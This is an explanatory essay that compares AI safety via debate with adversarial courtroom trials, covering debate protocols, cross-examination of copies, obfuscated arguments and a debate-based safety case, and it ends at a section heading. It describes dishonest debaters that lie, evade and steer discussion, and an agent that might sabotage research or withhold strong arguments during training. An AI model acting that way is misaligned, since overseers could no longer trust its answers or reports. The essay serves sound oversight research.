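# The courtroom as a model for AI safety via debate

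## What does AI debate share with a trial, and where does it differ?

AI safety via debate is a proposed way to supervise AI systems that know or understand more than their human supervisors. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, introduced it in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two AI systems answer a question and argue over their answers before a human judge, who picks the winner, and training rewards each system for winning. The hope is that a judge who could never have answered the question alone can still tell which side has the better argument. The setup clearly resembles a trial, but how far the resemblance goes is less clear, since the proposal grew out of computer science and owes little to law.

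### Rewarding answers that nobody can check

Developers often train an AI system by asking people to rate its behaviour and rewarding whatever they rate highly. This works when the raters can tell good behaviour from bad. Someone who could never steer a simulated robot through a backflip, for example, can still see whether the robot landed one. But some answers contain flaws too subtle for any rater to notice, and then the system is rewarded for looking right. *AI safety via debate*, OpenAI's 2018 announcement of the proposal, gives as examples an AI system working in computer security and one coordinating a large set of industrial robots.

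An obvious fix is to have another AI system point out the flaws. But its criticisms may also be wrong in ways the rater can't see, so they need criticism too. Irving and colleagues saw debate as the natural end of this regress. In a debate, two systems keep pointing out flaws in each other's arguments until the rater has seen enough to decide.

Courts face a version of the same problem when a case depends on technical evidence. In an adversarial system, such as those of the United States, Britain and India, the opposing parties gather and present evidence, and a neutral trial judge or jury decides. This system rests on the assumption that competition is the best way to find the truth, according to the United Nations teaching module *Adversarial versus inquisitorial legal systems* (UNODC, 2018). Each side may call expert witnesses to explain matters outside common knowledge to a lay jury.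 In an inquisitorial system, such as Italy's, the trial judge gathers evidence, questions witnesses and decides the case, while the lawyers mostly react. Few countries use either system in a pure form. French criminal procedure, for example, starts with inquisitorial methods and later moves to adversarial cross-examination, according to Duke University's *Pathways to Justice* (2025).

In a courtroom, the expert witness most resembles an AI debater. *Juries Judging Science* (Hans, 2025) describes the lawsuits over the weedkiller Roundup, in which opposing scientists argued over whether the product had caused the plaintiffs' cancer. Some juries found for the plaintiffs and others for the manufacturer. Jurors need experts because they lack the experts' knowledge, yet they have to evaluate what the experts tell them. The American judge Learned Hand asked in 1901 how a jury could choose between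 two such witnesses. AI debate tries to help a single judge make that choice when the debaters may be more intelligent than any scientist.

### The game

In its simplest version the game has five steps:

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and decides who won.
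5. The game is zero-sum (whatever one player gains the other loses), so each debater tries to make its own victory as likely as possible.

The judge's instructions can be as plain as awarding the win to whoever said the most useful true thing.

AI debate depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If that is true, a debater who lies will lose to an opponent who exposes the lie, so both do best by telling the truth as convincingly as they can. Irving and colleagues offered some evidence for the claim but held that only experiments could settle whether it is true in a particular setting.

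"AI safety via debate" uses a running example about where to go on vacation. One debater, Alice, says Alaska. The other, Bob, says Bali, which sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice then points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. The judge, who had forgotten about the passport, switches to Alaska until Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one debater no longer expects another statement to change the judge's mind, and resigns. It doesn't end when the judge feels confident, because at several points the judge felt sure and was missing something.

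Alice and Bob leave out many points, including Bali's beaches, Alaska's pleasant summers and all of Hawaii. The full case for an answer is a tree of every argument, every reply to it, and every reply to those replies, which is too large for anyone to read. But a strong debater who picks the best available reply has in effect considered the other branches and rejected them, so the single path the debaters take is evidence about the whole tree. Similarly, an amateur watching two professionals play the board game Go can't evaluate the moves but can count the score at the end, and the winner is probably the better player. Following a single path also makes the debate rigid. If Alice had responded to Bali by switching to Hawaii, she would have lost, because she would have conceded that Bali beat Alaska.

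The researcher Wei Dai doubted that strong debaters would argue like this. In a discussion thread with the same title as the paper, *AI Safety via Debate*, Dai asked why Alice would bring up the passport if she knows that Bob has a good reply. Irving shared the dissatisfaction. Nobody had a clear picture of what a near-optimal debate in ordinary language looks like, and Irving suggested working it out on debates of two to four steps with more realistic counterarguments.

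### How a weak judge could check a hard answer

The formal case for debate comes from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the time or memory they take to solve. In this argument, the human judge is replaced by a computer program, H, that must finish in polynomial time. H's running time may grow like the square or cube of the question's length, for example, but may not double with every added character. The yes-or-no questions that H can answer unaided make up the class P.

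If an AI system gives H a proposed solution, x, along with the question, q, H only has to check x. The questions H can settle are then those in the class NP, where a "yes" has a proof that H can check quickly. For example, it can be very hard to find true-or-false values that satisfy a long list of logical conditions, but easy to check values that someone else has found.

When Alice has an opponent, she offers x, Bob replies with y, and the judge H rules on the pair. Alice can be sure of winning only if there is an x for which H(q, x, y) favours her whatever y Bob chooses. In a longer debate, she needs a first move such that, for every reply, she has a further move that works for every further reply, and so on, as in a forced win in chess. Irving and colleagues proved that for any problem in PSPACE there is a polynomial-time judge for whom optimal debate gives the right answer, with a number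 of moves that grows polynomially with the length of the question. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, and it includes perfect play in Go with a turn limit. The proof takes two lines, because a textbook result already puts every PSPACE problem into this alternating form.

For example, suppose Alice and Bob are debating how many primes there are below 2ⁿ. Testing one number is quick, but for n = 100 there are about 10³⁰ to test. Alice states a total for the whole range and one for each half, and the judge checks that the halves add up. If the overall total is false, at least one half's total must also be false, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half in two, and they repeat the process until a single number remains, which the judge tests.

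Suppose Alice claims that there are seven primes from 0 to 15, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). To reach seven, she says there are four from 0 to 7, which is true, and three from 8 to 15, which is false. Bob challenges the second count. Alice then claims one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15, and Bob challenges the count for 12 to 15. She claims that one of 12 and 13 is prime, and one of 14 and 15. Bob challenges the second pair, Alice says that 15 is the prime, and Bob challenges that too. The judge finds that 15 is divisible by three, so Alice loses after four challenges. For the numbers below 2¹⁰⁰, it would take a hundred. If Alice had said six and given the true count at every step, Bob's challenges would always have ended at a number she was right about, whichever ranges he chose.

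The theorem assumes that H never makes a mistake and that the debaters have unlimited computing power and always find the best move. Irving and colleagues said the complexity arguments were only analogies and did not expect practical systems to solve all of PSPACE. They also knew of no theory guaranteeing that self-play, in which an AI system learns by competing against copies of itself, settles on optimal play. Training could conceivably fall into a cycle in which both debaters become honest and forget how to expose lies for lack of practice, so that one can then win by lying again.

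To answer honestly about the primes, Alice has to know the true count, which may take an astronomically long calculation. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) later reduced the computing power needed, with protocols in which the honest debater can always succeed by simulating only polynomially many steps, even when the dishonest one may simulate exponentially many. These protocols can also handle AI systems whose behaviour involves chance. The halving trick cannot handle such systems because, when the question concerns a random process, a dishonest Alice can choose the noise so that each step looks plausible but the final result is extremely improbable.

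Tosca Lechner, Vinayak Pathak and colleagues (2026) raise a more basic objection in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*. They doubt that the gap between an AI and its judge is best described as a difference in computing power. No physical machine is likely to solve the worst cases of the hardest problems in NP, let alone those in PSPACE. When an AI system seems to solve such problems (their example is AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins), it has probably learned something about the cases that occur in nature. Its advantage would then come less from computing power than from knowing facts about the world that people haven't learned.

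An expert witness's advantage over a jury is often knowledge rather than reasoning ability. A toxicologist, for example, has read studies and run experiments that the jurors haven't. This kind of advantage is harder for a judge to deal with, because narrowing a dispute only helps if the judge can check the final point. Irving and colleagues had already noted that two debaters can't usefully argue over whether a coin landed heads if nobody ever shows the coin.

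Lechner and colleagues add that a winning strategy may exist without the debaters being able to learn it. In their model the debaters see only verdicts, never the true answers. One of their cases has a single yes-or-no question and two arguments for Alice to choose from. The good argument brings out the right answer whatever Bob replies, but with the useless one the verdict depends on his reply. If Alice opens with the wrong answer and the useless argument, and Bob replies weakly, she wins, has no reason to change and keeps giving the wrong answer. Bob may have no reason to improve either, because the usual worst-case scoring rates all his strategies equally, since an Alice with the good argument would beat them all. Scoring Bob only on the rounds he could have won fixes this case. But they also describe a class of questions on which opponents can err in half the rounds even with the better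 scoring, while partners who cooperate err at most once. If that result extends beyond toy cases, it counts against the courtroom as a model for training, because opposing counsel who planned the hearing together would no longer be running an adversarial trial.

### Where the law comes in

Irving's account of how the idea of debate arose, given in the Future of Life Institute interview *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019), does not mention courts. The idea began with amplification, Christiano's approach in which a person breaks a hard question into easier subquestions, an AI system answers those, and the person assembles the results. Irving had been considering a module that would explain an AI's answers, another that would explain the explanations, and so on, but for a long time this seemed ridiculous. Then AlphaGo, a Go program that got much of its strength from searching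 through a tree of possible moves during training, showed how well machines could learn zero-sum games. The stack of modules becomes such a game if one module looks for flaws and the next looks for flaws in the first module's criticisms.

Amplification is a more inquisitorial design than debate, since the person in charge decides what to ask. Irving gives an example of how that can fail. A group is assessing a job applicant, and none of them wants to be racist, but all of them are swayed by whether the name sounds white or black. It never occurs to them to ask about this, so no subquestion brings it up. A debater who could win by raising it would have a reason to do so. Christiano made a similar point in the *AI Safety via Debate* thread, where he said that amplification may never reach an error buried deep in the tree of subquestions, whereas a strategic debater could steer towards it. This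 was already his main argument for debates in 2015.

The 2018 paper discusses the law only briefly. Irving and colleagues call existing adversarial debates between humans "a useful analogy" and single out legal argument, in which experts explain details to judges or juries who have no knowledge of the field. They write that a better understanding of when legal arguments reach the truth would inform the design of AI debates. OpenAI's announcement mentions the comparison only in a parenthesis, which likens the debaters to expert witnesses arguing to convince a jury. Neither text offers the record of the courts as evidence that debate will work. Irving was, if anything, unenthusiastic about courts. When Dai asked why people don't already use such debates among themselves, Irving answered that it should be possible to design better debates than most of those humans have, partly because lawyers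 write the rules for legal debates.

A later forum post, *Parallels between AI safety by debate and evidence law*, suggests borrowing the rules of evidence, either by training debaters to avoid certain kinds of argument or by having a mediator screen those arguments out before the judge sees them. American federal courts already screen expert testimony in a similar way. If a party objects to an expert's testimony, the trial judge must find it more likely than not that the methods are reliable before the jury may hear it, according to the National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025). The 2018 game has no such gatekeeper and relies entirely on the opposing debater to expose unreliable arguments.

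### Sides, single flaws and what a verdict is for

A lawyer argues the client's case, whereas a debater picks its own answer, and both debaters may pick the same one. This mattered to Irving and colleagues because it means no player is assigned to fool the judge. Dai wondered what a debate between two parties who agree would look like. Irving replied that once both have given the same true answer, the rest of the game doesn't matter. The question is then how debaters behave near that point, and whether training draws them towards it.

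Experimental debates are closer to a trial than the proposal itself is, because the debaters mostly can't choose which side to argue. Irving and colleagues assigned one debater the truth and the other a lie in their own small test on images of digits. For debates between people, they recommended assigning sides at random, since people might tell the truth simply because they are inclined to. They reasoned that if an honest debater beats every liar, a debater free to choose will learn to choose honesty.

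Lord Denning, the English judge, pictured advocates putting weights into the scales one after another while the judge watches which way the balance tilts. In an AI debate, a debater can win by refuting just one of the opponent's points, even if the others stand, because otherwise a short debate could not stand in for the whole tree of possible arguments. Judges may find this rule unnatural. If Bob makes one stirring point and one weak one, and Alice shows that the weak one was misleading, the judge may still believe the stirring one.

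The rule also fits badly with a case built from many pieces of weak evidence, such as a circumstantial case in court. Irving and colleagues proposed that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only when the debater has overstated it. Dai objected that even a well-calibrated Alice will be overconfident on some points by chance, so Bob can ignore half of her points, spend twice as long on each of the others and attack the worst. Christiano was fairly optimistic that some mechanism could deal with this.

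Lawyers also differ in talent and budget, and the Duke University article lists unequal resources as a drawback of adversarial trials. Two AI debaters can be copies of one model, which should even out their abilities. Christiano didn't think this was a large advantage, because one model may still be better at arguing one side of a question than the other. Unlike lawyers, AI debaters could also be allowed to read each other's activations, the intermediate results of their computation. Irving and colleagues thought this would make intentional lies trivial to discover, if not to refute.

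The largest difference may be the purpose of the verdict. In a trial it settles the case, while in AI debate it is a training signal that changes the debaters, and the particular question may hardly matter. Since human time is expensive, most verdicts would come from a model that has learned to predict human ones. After training, a user can take a debater's opening answer without holding a debate, trusting that the debater has learned to open with answers it could defend. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) examines whether a weaker judge gives a stronger model better reward labels with the help of a debate than from the answer alone.

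A jury's mistake mainly affects the parties to one case, but a debate judge's mistake goes into training a system that will answer many other questions. Lechner and colleagues found that such mistakes can multiply. They constructed problems that cooperating debaters can learn with d wrong answers if the judge is always right, but on which k wrong verdicts lead to a number of wrong answers proportional to d times k. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the labels themselves, k wrong labels add roughly k mistakes plus smaller terms.

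## How does cross-examination work in AI debate, and what does it fix?

A judge makes fewer mistakes when a dishonest debater can't change its story partway through the debate. The 2018 proposal had no cross-examination, but its small experiment on images of digits already showed how much this matters.

Irving and colleagues used images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Both debaters saw the image, but the judge didn't. One debater argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, and they took turns revealing single pixels, four or six in all. Neither could lie about a pixel, but the debater arguing for the false digit could pick misleading ones. The judge was a neural network classifier trained to recognise digits from a handful of random pixels.

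In one version of the game, the liar had to name a false digit at the start and won only if the judge rated that digit above the true one. In the other, the liar did not have to commit to a digit and won if the judge's best guess was any wrong digit.

| Pixels shown | Judge's accuracy on random pixels | Honest wins, lie not fixed | Honest wins, lie fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |
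| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |

Once the liar has committed to "nine", the honest debater can reveal pixels that a nine wouldn't have. An uncommitted liar can wait to see which pixels are revealed, then argue for whichever wrong digit fits them. With four pixels and the honest debater moving first, uncommitted liars won almost half the games. The lies that worked even after a commitment were mostly claims that the digit was an eight or a nine, such as calling a five an eight. The debaters could reveal only pixels that were part of the digit, so the honest one couldn't show that a stroke was missing.

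These debaters were search programs that tried 10,000 continuations before each move and checked them against the judge, which no lawyer can do with a jury. Committing to a digit is also easier than committing to an argument in ordinary language, where a debater can be vague about any of the many words the argument rests on.

### Physics puzzles

In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI tried debates in ordinary language, with people standing in for the AI systems. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes how the team settled on questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that require a good grasp of concepts but little mathematics. One asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. Two debaters who understood the physics argued before judges who didn't, one defending the right answer and the other a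 worse one. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time, with at most ten minutes to read the debate and decide.

The early, free-form debates were unreliable even with smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters dodged questions. In one debate, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same if the ice had frozen unevenly. The dishonest one pretended not to understand and asked a new question. Dishonest debaters also steered the discussion away from their weak points. If they chose how to break the problem down, their argument could lead to the wrong answer even if each claim in it was true.

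The team replaced free discussion with structured rounds:

1. Both debaters simultaneously make an argument of two to four short claims.
2. Both object to parts of the other's argument.
3. Each debater concedes or challenges the objections to its own argument.
4. One challenged objection becomes the whole subject of the next round.
5. When the debate reaches a depth limit, or no challenged objections remain, the judge decides it on the last round.

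By then the dispute should be narrow enough for a layperson to settle. To make the test harder, the team let the dishonest debater choose which objection to pursue.

Narrowing the dispute also revealed that claims could be ambiguous. An argument had to fit into 250 characters, too few to define an unfamiliar concept, and a claim lost much of its context when it moved to the next round. In one debate, about an iceberg floating in a tub with a large air bubble inside it, the dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and pushes aside more water, so the tub overflows. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, it does push aside more water, but the tub needn't overflow, because the air had been pushing water aside too. If it means the ice and the air together, pushing aside more water would make the tub overflow, but the amount doesn't increase.

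The dishonest debater could make an ambiguous argument that failed on either reading, and always switch to the reading that the current objection didn't address. Pointing out the switch took more space than the honest debater had. The judge couldn't rule against debaters for being vague, because the need to be brief could make honest debaters vague too.

### Questioning an earlier copy

The team's remedy was to let a debater question a copy of its opponent, taken from the moment the opponent wrote the claim being questioned. The copy therefore has no information about later objections or which part of the argument is now under attack. Questions and answers are each limited to 200 characters. The questioner can ask several times, perhaps ten, and quote the most useful answer, so the judge doesn't have to read the others.

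In the iceberg debate, the honest debater would ask a copy of the opponent whether "the iceberg's displacement" includes the air. If the copy says no, the honest debater attacks the step from greater displacement to an overflowing tub. If it says yes, the honest debater attacks the claim that the iceberg sinks lower, because the air escapes instead of sinking. The copy can't pick the safer answer without knowing which attack is coming. If several copies give different answers, the honest debater shows the judge the contradiction.

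Barnes and colleagues work through a similar case with prime numbers. The dishonest debater claims that there are nine primes up to 20, when there are eight. The next round examines its claim that five of them are no greater than 10, when there are four (2, 3, 5 and 7). To reach five, the debater needs two primes "between 5 and 10" on top of the three up to 5. The phrase doesn't make clear whether 5 counts. If it does, 5 and 7 make two, but the argument has counted 5 twice, so the total is wrong. If it doesn't, only 7 is left. Under cross-examination, the dishonest debater says that the phrase means greater than 5 and at most 10. The honest debater now knows to attack the claim that there are two such primes, and the judge only has to check five numbers for a second prime.

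A debater might also avoid committing to anything, for example by replying that the question is badly framed. The opponent can quote that reply later, which should stop the debater from relying on the claim. Barnes and colleagues still thought that some mixture of evasion and inconsistency might defeat the rule.

The evidence that cross-examination works in practice is thin. The team reported that it seemed to help. But in a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan for the podcast AXRP, Beth Barnes thought "experiments" was a slightly strong word for the work, and pointed out that nobody can save a copy of a human debater. One substitute for a saved copy, which the team hadn't tested, gives each debater a partner who waits outside. The partner reads the debate only up to the disputed claim and answers the same question. If the questioner's partner can tell which of the two answers came from the person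 outside, the questioner's team wins. A commenter objected that a blind guess is right half the time, so any team that expects to lose would want to call for this test.

AI systems are easy to copy, but training them with cross-examination may be unstable. Cross-examination rewards a debater for agreeing with its own copies while being unpredictable to its opponent, which is also a copy. Barnes and colleagues compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two identical players. Teammates lose unless they make the same move, and they have no secret way to agree on one. Barnes and colleagues thought the game had no equilibrium, in which case training might never stabilize.

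### From PSPACE to NEXP

In theory, cross-examination greatly extends what debate can settle. The 2018 theorem showed that ordinary debate can settle problems in PSPACE. It can't go further, because a computer with enough memory for one transcript can work through every possible debate in turn and find out who wins. Barnes and colleagues reported that questioning copies of a debater raises the limit to NEXP, the class of problems whose solutions may be exponentially long and can be checked in exponential time.

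Suppose Alice makes a false claim about the final state of a computation that takes 2ⁿ steps. If each state is short, the halving trick from the prime-counting debate works, with steps in place of numbers. But if one state is longer than the whole transcript, Alice can only describe it loosely, and an enormous number of exact states may fit her description. When her descriptions of the beginning, middle and end of an interval are all vague, Bob can't feasibly ask enough questions to work out which half to challenge.

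Cross-examination solves this by letting Bob question copies of Alice from the start of the debate. He can ask about any single bit of any state, and the copies don't know which part of the computation is now in dispute. If they usually give the same answer for each bit, Alice has in effect committed to the entire computation without anyone writing it down. Bob is a copy of the same model, so he can predict those answers and trace the mistake to one step. If Alice's answers for the few bits involved match the copies' answers, the judge can see that the step is wrong. Otherwise, Bob can quote a copy to expose the contradiction.

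Complexity theorists already knew of a similar jump in interactive proofs, where a weak verifier questions a powerful prover that it doesn't trust. With one prover, the verifier can settle exactly the problems in PSPACE. With two provers that can't communicate, it can settle those in NEXP, as László Babai, Lance Fortnow and Carsten Lund proved in 1991. Neither prover knows what the verifier has asked the other, so they have trouble keeping a lie consistent.

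In their 2023 paper on doubly-efficient debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues define cross-examination in much the same way, as questions to independent copies that can't communicate. Making such a copy of a language model only requires running it again without the earlier messages. Alice can then write out a whole computation, Bob points to where he sees a mistake, and the judge reads only that part. Copies also stop a dishonest Alice from choosing the random outcome when a question involves chance. Each debater asks a copy of the other for a random number, and the protocol combines the two numbers so that neither side controls the result.

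The classical theorems about interactive proofs don't apply directly to human judges, because they require an exact definition of what counts as correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that the main theorems fail when the verifier has to treat human judgement as a black box, and that competition between provers can make up for this. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) develops single-prover protocols for the same kind of setting.

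None of these papers develops the comparison with a court. A witness on the stand has often prepared with a lawyer, knows what the case is about and can see where the questions are heading, whereas an earlier copy of a debater can't see what came later. Questioning the copy is more like questioning witnesses whom the court has kept apart, or reading a witness's pretrial deposition back to the jury after the witness changes their story. But separate witnesses may honestly remember an event differently, while the copies start with identical knowledge, so a contradiction between them is more suspicious. A debater can also ask a copy the same question ten times, each time as if it were the first, and show the judge only the best answer, which no lawyer can do with a witness.

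### Flaws that nobody can find

Cross-examining a copy of a debater can only reveal what the debater knows. Barnes argued both sides of a physics debate about which of two pipes squirts water further. Barnes was confident that without friction they must squirt equally far, since otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. But an argument from Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's pressure to its speed, implied that one pipe would squirt further, and Barnes couldn't find the mistake in it.

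Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* describes obfuscated arguments, which are long false arguments whose flaw neither debater can locate, even if one of them knows that a flaw exists. Their simplest example concerns RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, so it must have smaller prime factors. A dishonest debater denies this by claiming that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. At least one of these claims is false, but an honest debater who could always tell which one would be able to factor the number. Cross-examination doesn't help, because the dishonest debater doesn't know where the flaw is either and can answer every question consistently.

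This example probably wouldn't fool a judge, because the honest debater could explain that factoring a number is much harder than testing whether it is prime. The physics arguments were harder to tell from honest ones, and Barnes and Christiano thought they could construct a similar dishonest argument for every puzzle they had been studying. The dishonest debater picks a relevant subclaim that would have about an even chance of being true if the answer were wrong, argues that it supports the answer, and then defends the subclaim in the same way. After many repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to defend almost anything.

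Judges can't just reject long arguments, because honest ones are long too. Barnes and Christiano give two honest argument trees with about 30 claims each, and less than half of each tree is filled in. The largest disagreement over a claim at the end of a branch is between roughly 100% and 96% confidence, a difference that a layperson can hardly be expected to judge.

Obfuscated arguments weaken the NEXP result, which, like the PSPACE theorem, assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. If they are limited to polynomial time, a judge can trust only conclusions in MA, a class much like NP except that the checker may use randomness. In practice, the judge can trust an argument only if it is small enough for the debaters to search for flaws, or robust enough to stay correct despite a few flaws.

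### Putting a probability on each claim

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes who has to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, only has to give a probability for each. Alice then picks a subclaim to pursue and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. In each round, the protocol checks whether Bob's probabilities for the subclaims fit the one he gave for the claim they came from. In the last round, it compares his probability with a human judgement. Alice gains more when Bob's error is larger, but only if she has its direction right.

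Suppose Alice presents ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater can tell which. Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false, though he is certain that the argument as a whole fails. Whichever subclaim Alice picks is probably true, in which case Bob's estimate is off by only a tenth. If she uses the same tactic in the next round, he is off by at most a hundredth, so she gains almost nothing from an argument whose flaw she can't find herself.

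Bob's advantage is a problem for an honest Alice because he can spread small doubts over many true subclaims. Her argument therefore has to be stable, meaning that if each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong, for some fairly small ρ. Suppose two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, and Alice claims that a majority do. To overturn the majority, at least a sixth of all the studies would have to be wrong, which is a quarter of the favourable ones, so ρ is 4. An argument that requires all of a hundred claims to be true has a ρ of 100.

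Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect arguments to be stable when the truth depends on many pieces of uncertain evidence, as in empirical science and law. The protocol would therefore suit a circumstantial case better than one that depends on a single alibi. Mathematical proofs are usually too delicate to be stable, so the researchers suggest having a computer check any that an argument contains. If Alice can find only unstable arguments for a true answer, the protocol rejects them. This makes the protocol less useful, but an honest Bob can still defeat false arguments.

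Under the theorem, Bob needs only moderately more computing power than Alice, but the result is less practical than it sounds. Each round can have only a few subclaims, because the computing power Bob needs grows exponentially with their number. The proof also relies on a procedure for constructing Bob that nobody could run, because it needs the true answers. A good Bob therefore exists, but training may not find him. An early preprint defined stability in a way that caused an error in the main theorem, which three of the authors later corrected.

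In October 2026, Li, Xun and colleagues presented a simpler protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*. Alice states an answer to each subclaim. Bob can win at once by showing that her argument is too sensitive to small errors. Otherwise, he picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities that depend on how much the conclusion relies on each. If Alice says that 50 of 99 papers support her, one bad paper would overturn the majority, so her argument is too sensitive and she loses. If she says that two-thirds support her but most are actually against her, a random pick from the papers she relies on has at least a one in four chance of exposing a lie.

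Over several rounds these chances multiply. With three rounds and a ρ of 4, Bob catches a false answer at least once in 64 debates on average, so a few hundred debates will almost certainly expose it. With 99 subclaims per round, checking every branch would take almost a million judgements. Bob only has to understand the structure of the argument well enough to take a fair sample, even if he doesn't know where the flaw is.

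In this protocol, honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. This guarantee holds for every question, whereas the 2025 guarantee holds only on average, and Bob's winning strategy there may depend on Alice's. Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do substantially better on these problems if it uses human judgement only as a black box.

### What a safety case would still need

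Even a sound protocol is only part of the argument that a particular AI system is safe. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, set out what else a developer would have to show. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a given setting. Their example is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for instance by reporting false results. The developer would have to defend four claims:

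- Training has taught the agent to play the debate game well.
- Playing well means giving mostly correct answers.
- Continued training keeps the error rate low once the agent is in use.
- The setting can tolerate the errors that remain.

The claim about training has the largest gap. A debater might avoid certain strong arguments during training so that training never reinforces them. Buhl and colleagues had ideas for detecting this but no reliable method. The newer protocol may make honest play easier to learn, but it can't stop a debater from withholding those arguments.

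The second claim depends on stable arguments and good human judgements. Random mistakes by judges should average out over training, but a shared bias will push the debaters in the same direction every time. The fourth claim limits the whole case to settings where serious harm would require many bad actions. Buhl and colleagues concluded that the argument was not very strong with the techniques of the time.

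They also noticed that prover-estimator debate loses the check that cross-examination provided on shifting meanings. Alice can use a term in one sense in one subclaim and in another sense in the next, and a judge who sees only the final subclaim may never notice, which is the iceberg problem again. Buhl and colleagues hope later protocols can combine the two methods.

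## Do adversarial courts find the truth?

Every debate protocol relies on human judgement at some point, and adversarial courts have for centuries relied on people to judge between partisan arguments. If such arguments reliably led juries and trial judges to the truth, that would be some reason to expect the same of AI debate. Lawyers have long disagreed about whether they do so in court, and experiments have settled very little.

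### The case for partisan lawyers

Lord Eldon, an English Lord Chancellor, held that "truth is best discovered by powerful statements on both sides of the question". Lord Denning quoted him approvingly in a 1957 judgment, discussed in Leslie Thomas's *Does The Adversarial System Serve Us Well?* (2023). The idea is that each side has a reason to look for whatever the other leaves out. Gerald Walpin's *America's Adversarial and Jury Systems* (2003) adds that a trial judge who investigates may stop too soon, because the judge has a growing caseload and a limited budget. A lawyer, who owes loyalty to the client, has more reason to continue. Walpin, a litigator for over 45 years, also points out that a client can replace a bad lawyer but not a bad judge.

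Another argument for adversarial trials is that the fact-finder can suspend judgement for longer because they have no questions to prepare. An inquisitorial judge has to know something about the case to question witnesses usefully, and so typically reads a file beforehand that summarises what they can say. In *Presentation of Evidence and Factfinding Precision* (1975), Mirjan Damaška warns that the judge forms a tentative theory from the file, asks questions that follow from it, and may be more receptive to answers that fit. He was sceptical of many of the arguments for adversarial trials, but counted this as a real advantage.

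The American evidence scholar John Henry Wigmore called cross-examination "the greatest legal engine ever invented for the discovery of truth". A hostile questioner may be better than a neutral one at exposing a faulty memory or a lie. Damaška was much less certain of this benefit. Germany's 1877 code of criminal procedure allowed cross-examination, but German courts still weren't using the provision when he wrote almost a century later.

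### What the critics object to

Jerome Frank, the American judge who wrote *Courts on Trial* (1949), was the best-known early critic of the adversarial system. Marvin Frankel, also a judge, and the law professor John Langbein criticized it in the 1970s and 1980s. Keith Findley's *Adversarial Inquisitions* (2012) cites all three for the charge that parties who want to win will coach witnesses, suppress facts, surprise their opponents and manipulate the fact-finder.

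Langbein argued that skilful coaching leaves witnesses less able, or less willing, to tell the whole truth. Findley cites a 1980 study by Blair Sheppard and Neil Vidmar that gives this some support. After a simulated lawyer interviewed witnesses, their testimony tilted towards that lawyer's side. Witnesses can do this without lying. According to Damaška, they may fill gaps in their memory with whatever the lawyer seems to expect, and later mistake these additions for memories. Walpin replies that other people will talk to witnesses even if lawyers can't, and that showing someone a document often corrects an honest mistake.

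Cross-examination ought to expose coached testimony, but it can also discredit an honest witness. Frankel called it "equally lethal for heroes and villains". It may also fail to unsettle mistaken witnesses. Gary Wells and colleagues found in 1981 that warning prosecution witnesses to expect a hostile cross-examination made them more confident, especially when they were mistaken. Other research that Findley cites found that liars become more believable over successive interviews, and that observers are worse at judging prepared statements than unprepared ones.

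Findley's main complaint is that adversarial testing only works when the two sides have roughly equal resources, and an American prosecutor usually has the police, the crime laboratory and most of the evidence. A 1987 study found that court-appointed defence lawyers in New York City had investigated only 27% of their homicide cases, 12% of other felonies and fewer than 8% of misdemeanours. Walpin answers that expensive lawyers take some cases for free and aren't always better. That may be true, but it does little to help a defendant whose lawyer never investigated the case.

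Putting a neutral official in charge isn't obviously better. Thomas describes Jacqueline Hodgson's 2001 study of French criminal investigations, in which supervising prosecutors tolerated aggressive questioning by police who wanted confessions. In one area, suspects were arriving in court bloodstained. The prosecutor told the police that this looked bad, but didn't ask how it had happened.

### Two experts and a jury

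The critics disagree with Walpin most directly about expert witnesses. German courts usually choose a single expert for each field. Walpin objects that recognised experts can sincerely disagree, so a court that picks someone with the majority view may never hear a correct minority view. Findley replies, in effect, that disagreement in an American courtroom is poor evidence of disagreement among scientists, because each side selects and pays experts who will say what it wants. The Australian judge Ray Finkelstein, whose criticisms Thomas reports, wants courts to control the appointment of experts.

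None of this establishes what jurors do when two experts contradict each other. The second expert may teach them where the first expert's methods are weak, or they may conclude that experts will say anything and ignore both. Either way they would become more cautious about the first expert, so caution alone doesn't show that they have learned anything. A useful experiment would vary the quality of the first expert's evidence and check whether hearing a second expert makes jurors reject bad evidence more often than good.

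In AI debate, a judge who distrusts both debaters will probably fall back on whatever seemed plausible beforehand. Training would then reward debaters for agreeing with the judge's first impression, which is the problem debate was supposed to solve.

### Adversarial trials in the laboratory

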